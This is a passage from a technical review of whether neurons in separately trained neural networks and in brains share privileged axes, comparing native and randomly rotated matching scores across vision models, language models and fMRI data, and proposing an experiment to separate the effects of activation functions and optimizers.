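Godfrey and colleagues stitched together 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs that had reached about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the connecting layer could apply any linear map to the channels and add a constant, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder the channels and rescale them by positive factors, which are the changes that a ReLU layer permits, the loss in accuracy stayed below about 10 percentage points in all but one layer.

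If the two networks had the same neurons up to order and scale, the restricted layer could have connected them without any loss. The remaining gap is evidence that their neurons differ in other ways too. It may overstate the difference, because there were too many reorderings to try them all and Godfrey and colleagues used an approximate search that can miss the best one.

They also argue that reordering and rescaling account for a substantial part of the variation between seeds, because low-rank linear maps did worse despite having more parameters. For $n$ channels, rescaling has $n$ parameters and a rank-1 map has $2n-1$. But a rank-1 map combines all the channels into a single value, while rescaling keeps them separate, so we would expect the rank-1 map to lose more accuracy. A more informative control would be to rotate the first network's activations at random and then stitch by reordering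 and rescaling. A sharp rise in the penalty would mean that the success of the original stitching depended on the neuron axes.

The activation function had the effect expected from the intertwiner group. Godfrey and colleagues tested ResNet-20s with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The penalties were similar for every slope they tried below 1. At a slope of 1, the function is linear and no longer restricts the axes.

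Comparing the activations directly also shows a partial match. Godfrey and colleagues scaled each channel to the same length, paired channels one-to-one and calculated a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score was 0.62 at one layer of the Myrtle CNNs and 0.44 at a deeper one, which by the score's definition correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.71 and 0.38 between paired channels. Allowing any rotation, instead of only reorderings, raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.51.

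### ImageNet networks before and after rotation

Kapoor and colleagues ran the rotated control on larger networks. They trained pairs of ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional design without residual connections) on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. They matched the channels of each convolutional layer one-to-one, before and after randomly rotating one network's channels. The table gives each network's lowest and highest layer values.

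| Network and training images | Native score | Rotated score | Native advantage, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10 to 202 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3 to 181 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22 to 81 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42 to 90 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.247 to 0.752 | 0.215 to 0.689 | 6 to 51 |
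| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.254 to 0.828 | 0.242 to 0.828 | −3 to 35 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.277 to 0.769 | 0.239 to 0.661 | 6 to 64 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 0.273 to 0.758 | 0.231 to 0.684 | 2 to 35 |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the percentages as drops caused by rotation, but a score that stays positive can't drop by 202%. The figures make sense if they are relative to the rotated score, in which case one ResNet-18 layer has a native score about three times its rotated one. The lowest native and rotated scores may also come from different layers, so subtracting 0.154 from 0.202 may not give the gap for any single layer.

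In every ImageNet network, the neuron axes matched better than random axes at every layer. On CIFAR-100 the advantage was generally smaller, and in at least one ResNet-50 layer random axes matched slightly better. The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because Kapoor and colleagues describe training one pair of networks for each design, and their error bars show variation between groups of test images, not between pairs of training runs.

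The native scores were all well below 1 and fell with depth, as did the Procrustes and linear regression scores. Procrustes scored higher than one-to-one matching, and linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes. A rotation can therefore account for most of what any linear map can predict about the other network, but a reordering of neurons can't.

Class labels aren't necessary for the effect. Kapoor and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with momentum contrast, a method that teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image without labels. Rotation lowered these networks' average one-to-one score by about 15%.

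In Vision Transformers, by contrast, the native and rotated scores were statistically indistinguishable. Kapoor and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds, using each layer's vectors for the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. They suggest that GeLU gives these networks more freedom to rotate their axes than ReLU would, but GeLU is stricter than ReLU, since it permits only reorderings of the neurons it acts on. A likelier explanation is that the class token's vectors come from the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts.

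The similarity between networks also depends on the images used to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues compared ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers remained about as similar as on unaltered images, but the deeper layers became less similar. Similarity in the deeper layers was lowest on the image sets that the networks classified worst. The comparison used Procrustes, which measures the geometry of the activations rather than matching individual neurons, but the result is still a reason to test deep neurons on more than one kind of image before concluding that they recur.

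### Why the studies disagree about untrained networks

In the ImageNet networks, untrained pairs scored lower than trained ones under all three measures, whereas Brown and colleagues found that untrained pairs scored higher in all but their narrowest networks. Neither study applied the other's analysis to its own networks, so any explanation for the disagreement is an inference.

Width alone probably isn't the reason. The layers of a standard ResNet-18 have 64 to 512 channels, about as many as those of a ResNet-20 widened four to eight times. The ImageNet networks are therefore similar in width to some of the networks in which Brown and colleagues studied the effect of training, and not just to the narrowest ones.

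The choice of images may matter more. CIFAR-10 images are small and fall into only ten classes, so networks may be freer to solve the task with different features. Rotation had a smaller effect on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which is consistent with this. However, Kapoor and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-100 raised the Procrustes scores of later layers, so small images don't prevent networks from becoming more alike in their geometry. It is unknown whether the same training raised or lowered a covariance-based score like that of Brown and colleagues.

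Averaging over layers could also hide opposite trends. In the ImageNet networks, the similarity of the first convolutional layers changed little with training, and in some cases fell slightly. Deeper layers became much more similar, and the average Procrustes score rose by 145% in the first half of the network and by 494% in the second. For the ResNet-20s' average to fall with training, their early layers would have to lose far more similarity than Kapoor and colleagues observed, or their deeper layers would have to gain far less.

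The scores themselves treat neurons differently. Brown and colleagues define permutation correlation with covariances, which give more weight to neurons that vary more, while Kapoor and colleagues report correlations. Suppose two neurons with a standard deviation of 10 have a correlation of 0.9, and two with a standard deviation of 1 have a correlation of 0.1. The average correlation is 0.5, but the sum of the covariances, divided by its largest possible value, is

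$$\frac{90+0.1}{100+1}\approx0.89.$$

If training makes some neurons vary much more than others, the two scores can therefore change by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

A related difference concerns batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages collected during training. An untrained network has no useful averages yet. Brown and colleagues recalculated them before measuring their networks, which puts the channels of trained and untrained networks on a comparable scale. Kapoor and colleagues don't describe such a step. If they kept the initial values, the activations of their deeper untrained layers could have had quite different statistics.

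Untrained neurons might also match well by chance if their inputs vary in only a few directions. Suppose the inputs have two dimensions and each network has a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons with random weights and no biases. Each neuron responds most strongly to one random direction in the plane, so nearly every neuron has a close counterpart in the other network. Something similar happens in the first layer of an image classifier. A typical filter there covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which gives 27 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are usually so alike that most of the variation lies in a few directions. Widening the layer adds more random filters and improves the match. Training could then lower the matching score by making the filters more specialised.

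The same example shows a weakness in the rotated control. After a random rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of 1,000 neurons and usually does not respond to a single direction as one ReLU neuron does. One-to-one matching would therefore give a lower score after rotation, even though both networks are untrained. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that ReLU activations are never negative, and that the only rotations or reflections that keep every non-negative vector non-negative are reorderings. A rotated ReLU layer therefore contains negative values, which no other seed could have produced.

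Some of the native advantage in the ImageNet networks may therefore come from the ReLU rather than from what the networks learned. Measuring the effect of rotation before and after training, in both ResNet-20s and ResNet-18s and with both scores, would separate these two sources and show whether the studies disagree. The raw match can fall during training while the native advantage grows. For example, if the native and rotated scores are both 0.6 before training and then fall to 0.4 and 0.25, the networks have become less alike overall, but the native advantage has grown from 0 to 0.15.

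### Shared axes in brains and networks

Neuroscientists study a similar question, because two people's brains are in some ways like two training runs. Khosla and colleagues tested for privileged axes in recordings from several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Their 2025 conference abstract gives no effect sizes. The full results were published in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues' description of them, the neuron axes of these perceptual systems come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

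Khosla and colleagues also report that the shared axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas, and that they improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. Srivastava and colleagues add that some axes in high-level visual areas respond selectively to faces, places and food, which could reflect how much these categories matter to people. But artificial networks also develop neurons that are selective for classes of object, even though none of these classes matter to them.

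Kapoor and colleagues compared the visual areas of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs in a brain scanner. They used soft matching because the number of measured units differed between people. Procrustes, which allows rotations, improved the match only slightly. In artificial networks, rotations improved it considerably more.

The scanner measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. The units that matched were therefore patches of cortex, and the result doesn't show that individual biological neurons recur from person to person. Nearby neurons in the visual cortex often have similar preferences, so a voxel can show the same preferences as the neurons in it. Noise could also make the rotations look less useful than they are, since a rotation fitted to noisy responses to at most 1,000 images may predict new responses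 poorly.

### Twelve language models

The broadest test on language models is the November 2026 study by de Varda and colleagues. It covers 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of Mamba, and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The largest has about 3 billion parameters. All are transformers except the Mamba models, which use a running state in place of attention. The units are the coordinates of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons.

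De Varda and colleagues ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They compared a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to the other 11 models and to a second version of it trained from a different seed. They scored each comparison in both directions, using best-match scoring with absolute correlations, and averaged the results over four depths.

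The average correlation was 0.27 in the neuron axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) was positive in all 12 pairs and nearly the same at every depth. The two Pythia seeds matched somewhat better than models from different families, with a correlation of 0.30 in the neuron axes, but rotation lowered it by about as much as for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore raised the overall similarity without noticeably increasing the advantage of the neuron axes over rotated axes.

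The gap of 0.02 between the native score of 0.27 and the random-axis score of 0.25 is small. As calculated earlier, rotating one of two identical 768-neuron layers would lower the score by about 0.88 if the neurons were uncorrelated. Since random axes score almost as high as native ones, most of the native score evidently comes from geometry that the models share. De Varda and colleagues also learned the best-matching rotation for each pair, which scored much higher than the neuron axes in every case. They therefore call the neuron axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but far from the best available.

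The researchers next replaced the second language model with recordings of the human language network, a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language. Nine people had read the same sentences in a scanner across two experiments. The researchers kept the voxels that responded most reliably and predicted each one from its best-matching model coordinate. They tested these predictions on passages not used for matching.

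| Experiment | Voxels | Random rotation | Neuron axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | most reliable | 0.054 | 0.065 | higher than native |
| 243 sentences | most reliable | 0.052 | 0.071 | higher than native |
| 384 sentences | all in language network | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | all in language network | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, all 12 models matched the brain better in their neuron axes than after a random rotation. With all voxels included, the improvement over random axes was about a third of that achieved by the best rotation the search found. That fraction is probably an overestimate, because a better rotation may exist.

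The correlations are very low, and noise in the recordings can't fully explain this. The responses of the most reliable voxels had an average correlation of only 0.089 between scanning sessions in one experiment and 0.131 in the other. But most people read each sentence in three sessions, and averaging across sessions reduces the noise. With the standard correction for averaging, a perfect predictor could still reach a correlation of about 0.5. Single coordinates therefore capture only a small part of what these voxels respond to, whichever axes one uses.

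The neuron axes matched linguistic features slightly better than random axes but worse than learned rotations, which reached correlations of 0.59 to 0.78. De Varda and colleagues tested 12 types of grammatical construction. On average, neuron axes did better than random axes on all 12, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The advantage tended to be larger for the forms of words, such as irregular participles and agreement, than for sentence structure alone.

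Across the brain data, the linguistic features and the other models, the average advantage was positive at all four depths examined. It was statistically significant in 28 of the 32 combinations of target and depth, so a favourable choice of layer is unlikely to explain it.

De Varda and colleagues suggest that the neuron axes may help a model separate different kinds of information. They base this on the linear readouts described earlier, whose weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the neuron axes than after random rotations.

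The evidence supports a limited conclusion. De Varda and colleagues fitted these readouts themselves, so the weights do not show which coordinates a model's own later layers rely on. They also measured concentration with kurtosis, which a few very large weights can dominate, as with outlier activations. They acknowledge that they did not test whether sparse readouts reduce interference.

### Geometry converges early, axes later

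Kapoor and colleagues found that the ImageNet classifiers came to share a geometry early in training. Most of the eventual similarity was already present after one epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The same was true when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, so the early similarity was not just a shared stage on the way to different solutions. But they measured it with Procrustes, so the result doesn't show that individual neurons matched after one epoch.

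For language models, de Varda and colleagues tested the axes directly by comparing two Pythia runs before and after rotation, at 29 points in training. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, and five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, have runs that differ only in seed and data order.

With random initial weights, the native advantage averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of training it had increased in all five sizes, to an average of 0.014 (range 0.009 to 0.017). Most of the increase came after about 60 billion tokens, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint. Unlike the ImageNet comparison, this one includes rotated untrained networks, so it shows that training produced most of the advantage.

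Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes similarity, a measure of shared geometry, peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens in the 160-million-parameter Pythia models. It then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens. The neuron axes gained most of their advantage after that peak. By another measure, representational similarity analysis, the geometry became more alike throughout training in the two largest models that de Varda and colleagues followed.

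In all but the smallest size of Pythia model, the native and rotated scores both peaked within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, then fell and only partly recovered, while the native advantage, the difference between them, slowly grew. Someone who compared only the native scores, as Brown and colleagues did in their ResNet-20s, could conclude from the fall that the neurons were becoming less alike, and would miss the growing native advantage.

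### Comparing vision with language

In the comparisons between language models, the neuron axes score about 8% higher than rotated axes. In ImageNet networks, this advantage varies by layer from 3% to 202%, but most of the networks had layers far above 8%. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language might favour mixed representations because a model must use the same activations for grammar, meaning and reasoning.

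The difference may have more to do with the kind of layer than the kind of data. The convolutional networks apply elementwise nonlinearities to their channels, while the language-model results come from the residual stream. The Vision Transformers help separate these explanations because they process images but have a residual stream like a language model's. Their class-token vectors showed no detectable advantage for the neuron axes, which would be unexpected if vision itself produced strongly privileged axes. The explanation based on layer type remains an inference, because those networks trained for only 25 epochs and an advantage as small as 0.02 could have gone undetected.

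The percentages are also hard to compare because the studies used different methods. Kapoor and colleagues used one-to-one matching, while de Varda and colleagues used best-match scoring, which can keep the rotated score high when the networks share a strong signal. The widths also differ, and most of the language-model pairs had different architectures, whereas the ImageNet figures in the table come from pairs that differed only in seed.

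An average advantage of 0.021 is also compatible with every coordinate matching its counterpart slightly better than a random direction would, or with about 3% of the coordinates having perfect counterparts and the rest having no advantage. Calculating the excess correlation of each coordinate, as Gurnee and colleagues did for MLP neurons, would distinguish these cases. They found that only about 1% to 5% of MLP neurons in GPT-2 models recur across seeds.

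## Judging what a match or a mismatch says about the cause

According to the symmetry-breaking argument, an activation function makes neurons meaningful by singling out their axes. The argument depends on training tending to place features along those axes. Comparing neurons across seeds is a weak test of this assumption.

A result supports an explanation only to the extent that it would be less likely if the explanation were false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the activation function aligns a layer's features with its neurons. Suppose also that neurons would match across seeds with probability 0.5 if it does, because each run might still arrange its features differently, and with probability 0.3 if it doesn't, because other causes can produce a match. A match then raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to about 63%, and a mismatch lowers it to about 42%.

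### Why a mismatch does not refute the argument

Even if the activation function makes some axes better than others, more than one set of axes may be good. Brown and colleagues found that random rotations did lasting damage to their networks, but networks trained from different seeds reached similar accuracy even though their neurons matched poorly. Superposition could explain how these two findings fit together.

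Suppose a layer of four ReLU neurons must carry six features that rarely occur together. Four neurons form six pairs, so the network can give each feature its own pair, and the next layer can identify a feature by which two neurons are active. Two training runs might assign the features like this:

| Neuron | Features in run A | Features in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 |
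| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5 |

The two runs store the same features equally well and differ only in that features 1 and 6 are swapped. But no neuron in run A shares more than two of its three features with any neuron in run B. If the features vary independently and by the same amount, each neuron's best correlation with any neuron in the other run is 2/3. There are 720 ways to assign six features to six pairs, or 30 if we ignore the order of the neurons. If all the features are equally common and equally useful, the task doesn't favor any of the 30, so which one a run learns depends on the seed.

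*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) calculates how much a matching score falls when two networks mix features differently in their neurons. If each neuron in one network carries a single feature and each neuron in the other is an equal mixture of $n$ features, the best correlations are $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.58 for three features. One-to-one matching gives a perfect score only if the two networks mix their features in the same way, apart from the order of the neurons.

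One experiment compared pairs of small autoencoders trained from different seeds to see whether training produces different arrangements of features across neurons. Each autoencoder had to pass 64 features through 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons. Each feature was active 10% of the time, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. The weights of these networks directly show which features each neuron carries. Even among the features that both networks represented, the arrangements differed so much that almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. Unlike in the four-neuron example, the features were not interchangeable, but the seed still strongly influenced their arrangement.

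Longon and colleagues then tried to undo the superposition with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, called latents, with only a few active at once. Each SAE had 64 latents, one for each feature. Matching latents instead of neurons greatly increased the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, and the score approached 1. With 8 neurons, the score fell, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

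Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison on ResNet-50s and Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet from different seeds, using 50,000 validation images. In a deep layer of each architecture, latents matched better than neurons. In an intermediate layer, latents matched better in the Vision Transformer but worse in the ResNet-50. They suggest that deeper layers represent sparser features, which makes superposition more likely. The ResNet-50 results are more relevant to the symmetry-breaking argument because they come from channels that feed directly into a ReLU, whereas the Vision Transformer results come from the output of MLP layers, where no elementwise function acts.

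Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could also have come from the SAEs creating a new representation, and their regression results give some reason for caution. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Latents also improved predictions of one person's brain responses to images, by 13.9% for the ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the Vision Transformer. But predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. If the SAEs had recovered the same features from both networks, latents should have predicted latents very well. Longon and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to accumulated reconstruction errors, so at best the SAEs recovered the features imperfectly.

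Superposition can also lower scores that ignore rotation. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analyse two networks that compress the same $n$ features into $m$ neurons through independent random mixtures. If the features are uncorrelated and the mixing weights are Gaussian, their formula gives an expected CKA of about

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

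For 64 features and 32 neurons, this is only 0.33. A linear map from one network to the other would explain about half the variance. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared all their features scored lower than pairs that shared only some features but compressed them less. Two networks can therefore have a low rotation-invariant score either because they represent the inputs differently or because they store the same features in different mixtures.

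Independent random mixtures are the worst case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may mix features in related ways. They also compared pairs of pretrained image models from two families, DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But they trained each pair's SAEs jointly, requiring each model's latents to reconstruct both models' activations. This training could have improved the predictions even without superposition.

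A mismatch counts against the convergence claim and against the idea that the task alone determines what each neuron does. Tests within a single network, such as checking whether its activations gather around the neuron axes, are more informative about the symmetry-breaking argument.

### Why a match does not confirm the argument

A high matching score alone shows very little about axes. The classifier of DePavia and colleagues is an extreme example. Under their theorem, the simplified Adam pushes every hidden neuron towards one direction or its opposite, whatever the initial weights. Neurons from different seeds would therefore match almost perfectly, but only because they all carry the same signal. Rotated coordinates would also carry it and match just as well.

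The native score minus the rotated score is more informative because, for any data, this gap averages zero unless something favours the neuron axes. But a reliably positive gap does not identify the cause.

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the early similarity of their image classifiers mainly to shared input statistics and architectural biases. Shared data could make two networks similar in geometry, which would raise both the native and the rotated scores. But it can't favour one set of hidden axes unless something else, such as an activation function, already distinguishes those axes. The data may then help determine which features end up on them. For instance, natural images might lead many networks to devote neurons to edges.

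Networks can also match because they inherited the same axes. When Brown and colleagues trained two networks with the same frozen early blocks, the correlation between their later neurons rose sharply, partly because residual connections carry the frozen output forward. They suspected that a linear residual stream might help fix the axes, so they also tested ResNet-20s with and without a ReLU after each residual addition. Sharing early blocks had much the same effect in both versions, so the inherited match does not require an elementwise function on the stream, though both versions kept the ReLUs inside their blocks. Networks four and eight times the normal width also gave similar correlations.

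The experiment shows that later layers tend to keep the axes set by earlier layers. It can't show why the first network developed those axes, because the second network was given them instead of learning its own. One could test whether inheritance is enough to explain the match by randomly rotating the frozen blocks' output, in a network with a linear stream, before training the later layers of both networks. If the networks still matched as well as before, inheritance would be enough, whichever axes they inherited. The same problem affects comparisons between two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, whose neurons may match because they started out identical.

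Adam is another possible cause. Its updates depend on the neuron axes but not on their order or signs, so it could make the same axes recur in a different order. De Varda and colleagues found a gap in the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts, which shows that axes can match without an activation function on the layer being compared. But Adam may not be the cause of that gap, because the stream might inherit its axes from MLP neurons.

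### When linear agreement forces neurons to match

*Contravariance Theory*, by Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi, gives a mathematical reason to expect matches, and this reason does depend on the activation function. The paper formalises an earlier idea from Rosa Cao and Yamins that a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so the solutions should be more alike.

Let $z^A$ and $z^B$ be the inputs to the activation functions in one layer of networks A and B. The layers are weakly aligned if $z^B = E(z^A)$ for every input to the networks, where $E$ is a linear map plus a constant that never sends two different points to the same point. They are strongly aligned if each neuron $j$ in A has its own counterpart $\pi(j)$ in B, with

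$$z^B_{\pi(j)}=\alpha_j z^A_j,\qquad \alpha_j\neq0.$$

In their main theorem, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at one layer and at the next, every "used" neuron in the earlier layer has a match. A ReLU neuron is used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the point where it switches on and the next layer gives its output some weight. The theorem also requires that no two neurons in the same layer switch at the same place.

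The proof follows the creases that ReLUs make. Write $\Phi(z)=W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+b$ for the step from one layer to the next. Weak alignment at both layers means that we can map from A to B before this step or after it and get the same result:

$$\Phi^B\big(E_\ell(z)\big)=E_{\ell+1}\big(\Phi^A(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side has a crease wherever a used neuron in A switches on, because its slope changes there. $E_{\ell+1}$ can't remove the crease, since it never sends a nonzero change of slope to zero. The left-hand side has creases only where neurons in B switch. Since the two sides are equal, their creases must coincide, so each used neuron in A switches in the same place as some neuron in B. Both neurons' inputs are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant, and two such functions that are zero on the same line or plane must be multiples of each other, so the neurons match.

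For example, suppose B's ReLU layer receives A's values rotated by 45 degrees. A's two neurons switch on or off along the axes, and B's along the diagonals. A linear map converts one network's values into the other's before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the networks' slopes change along different lines, so no linear map can match their values at the next layer if both neurons are used.

The conclusion fails without the assumptions. The copying networks from the first section agree linearly both before the ReLU and at the output, but their neurons don't match. In each network, pairs of neurons switch at the same place and their creases cancel, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The result also depends on the activation function. With an isotropic function, B could rotate A's values before the function and undo the rotation afterwards, so the networks would agree linearly at both layers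 with no neurons in common.

The definition of a match is loose for ReLU because it allows $\alpha_j$ to be negative. Two neurons matched with a negative $\alpha_j$ switch at the same place but are active on opposite sides, so they never respond to the same input. A researcher who matched neurons by their activations after the ReLU would not count them as the same neuron. For softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, Yamins and Nayebi prove a stricter version in which $\alpha_j$ must be 1.

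Real networks never agree exactly, so there is also an approximate version. Let $d$ be the number of neurons in A's layer and $m$ the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that architecture could reach the required loss. Let $\omega_\ell$ and $\omega_{\ell+1}$ be the root-mean-square errors of the two linear fits, and let $\lVert W^B\rVert$ be the most by which B's next weight matrix can stretch a vector. Then

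$$\text{share of neurons matched}\ \ge\ \frac md-\frac{\big(\lVert W^B\rVert\,\omega_\ell+\omega_{\ell+1}\big)^2}{\kappa^2 d}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the family of networks and on how closely neurons must agree to count as matched. The proof shows that $\kappa$ is positive but doesn't give its value, so the bound is hard to apply. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, the task requires 800, and the combined error in parentheses is 1. If $\kappa=0.1$, at least 70% of the neurons match. If $\kappa=0.01$, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any matches.

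Another result, the zippering theorem, requires two networks to agree linearly only at a final layer. If every earlier layer is minimal, meaning roughly that each neuron has a distinguishable effect on the layer's output, the neurons must match in the layer just before the final one, then in the layer before that, and so on. This holds for all possible weights except a set of measure zero. In the approximate version, the error can grow at each step back by a factor $L$ that depends on the layer. The theorem doesn't set a threshold for counting two neurons as matched, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. If we choose 0.9, and $L=2$ for ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the final error must be below about 0.002 to guarantee that half the neurons in the earliest layer match.

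### Whether the assumptions hold in trained networks

The main evidence from trained networks in *Contravariance Theory* comes from a 2025 study by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-like classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Up to a linear map, the networks matched closely before each activation function, much less closely after it, and closely again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the networks make real use of their nonlinearities and that the weights after each nonlinearity remove differences between seeds.

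The pattern does not fit exact neuron matching very well. If two neurons are positive multiples of each other before a ReLU, they remain so after it, so the ReLU should not reduce agreement. Small errors don't obviously explain a large drop either. Two neurons with Gaussian inputs centred on zero and a correlation of 0.9 before the ReLU still have a correlation of about 0.87 after it, though the correlation falls further for neurons that are rarely active. A large drop suggests that many neurons match only as mixtures of neurons, or have opposite signs.

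Linear agreement is also far from exact in other networks. Kapoor and colleagues found scores below 1 even with linear regression, and the scores declined with depth. Superposition could be one reason. In the example of 32 neurons carrying 64 features, two networks with identical features would fail the theorem's first condition by a wide margin.

It is unclear how many neurons a task requires. Yamins and Nayebi argue that having more parameters than necessary doesn't mean that most neurons in a layer are unnecessary. Larger language models keep improving, they note, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. But $m$ is the smallest number of neurons that could achieve the same loss, not the number that a trained network uses. If a 1,000-neuron layer could achieve the same loss with 200, the theorem guarantees matches for only 20% of its neurons, even with perfect linear agreement.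 Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating $m$ by narrowing, pruning or retraining individual layers, but leave those experiments to future work.

Only a small share of GPT-2's MLP neurons recur across seeds. This is a useful check because an elementwise function acts on GPT-2's MLP neurons, although that function is GeLU, which isn't one of the two covered by the main theorems. If the theorem extends to GeLU, either the linear agreement between the models isn't close enough or the models don't need most of their neurons to be distinct.

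The proof that exceptions have measure zero doesn't rule them out in trained networks, because training doesn't set weights at random. It may favour exceptional arrangements, such as pairs of neurons that cancel, a possibility Yamins and Nayebi leave open. Kapoor and colleagues question whether hard tasks force networks to become alike. If they did, similarity should grow as the networks learn to solve the task. But long before accuracy peaked, the classifiers they trained had become alike in geometry, though not necessarily in their neurons.

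The theory applies to a transformer's MLP neurons and, allowing for their free axes, to its attention heads. It predicts that residual streams will agree up to a linear map, but gives no reason for their individual coordinates to match. Yamins and Nayebi therefore argue that Kapoor and colleagues found no privileged axes in Vision Transformers because they looked in the residual stream. The small but consistent gap that de Varda and colleagues found in that stream needs a different explanation.

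### An experiment that would identify the cause

To separate the effects of the activation function and the optimizer, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. The activation function would be either elementwise or isotropic, and the optimizer would be either Adam or an equivariant one. Each of the four combinations would need several seeds, and the outcome would be the native score minus the rotated score. The experiment would have to exclude every other source of special axes, including shared layers, separate normalisation scales for each coordinate, and initial weights that favour certain directions. As in the earlier experiments with isotropic functions, an autoencoder would be a better choice than a classifier.

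The explanations predict different patterns in the gap:

| Explanation | Elementwise, Adam | Elementwise, equivariant | Isotropic, Adam | Isotropic, equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function alone | positive | positive | zero | zero |
| Adam alone | positive | zero | positive | zero |
| Either is sufficient | positive | positive | positive | zero |
| Both are necessary | positive | zero | zero | zero |
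| Shared data, with no special axes | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| Special axes, but a different arrangement in each run | near zero | near zero | near zero | zero |
| Shared layers or another source left in by mistake | positive | positive | positive | positive |

The last column is a check on the experiment, because a positive gap there would mean that something else still favours the neuron axes. If the gap is near zero everywhere, tests within single networks could show whether the data has no special axes or each run produced a different arrangement. Training on artificial data with known features, as Longon and colleagues did, would also show whether the networks had learned the same features in different mixtures.

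The causes may also interact. Suppose the gaps, in the order of the columns, are 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. Changing from an isotropic to an elementwise function adds 0.15 with either optimizer, so the effects of the two causes add up. If the first gap were 0.40, the elementwise function would add 0.35 with Adam but only 0.15 with the equivariant optimizer, so each cause would increase the other's effect.

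Matching neurons before the activation function avoids a problem with ReLU outputs, which can show a native advantage even in untrained networks. Before the function, Gaussian initial weights make every set of axes equally likely, so the expected gap is zero at the start. A convincing comparison also needs an equivariant optimizer that otherwise resembles Adam. Scalar-Adam is a good candidate because it adapts its step size but uses the same one for every weight. Singh proves that, in the limit of continuous training, dividing the whole gradient by a single changing number alters the speed of gradient descent but not its path. Adding ordinary gradient descent as a third optimizer would test whether this holds closely enough at practical step sizes.

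Researchers could also make the two possible causes favour different axes in the same network. Bird built activation functions whose special axes can point in any chosen directions. If a network used one of these functions with its axes rotated and was trained with ordinary Adam, the activation function would favour the rotated axes and Adam would favour the original coordinates. Researchers could then compare the matching scores along both sets of axes with the scores along random axes to see which cause had more influence.

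No published study appears to have measured this gap in all four combinations, but there is partial evidence for three of them:

| Combination | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise, Adam | a few GPT-2 MLP neurons recur across seeds, measured against randomly mixed axes | the same networks with another activation function or optimizer |
| Elementwise, equivariant | activations gather around the tanh axes in Bird's autoencoders | a comparison of neurons across seeds, with a rotated control |
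| Isotropic, Adam | none that compares neurons across seeds | the whole combination |
| Isotropic, equivariant | activations tend to stay spread out when nothing else favours particular axes | a check that the gap across seeds is zero |

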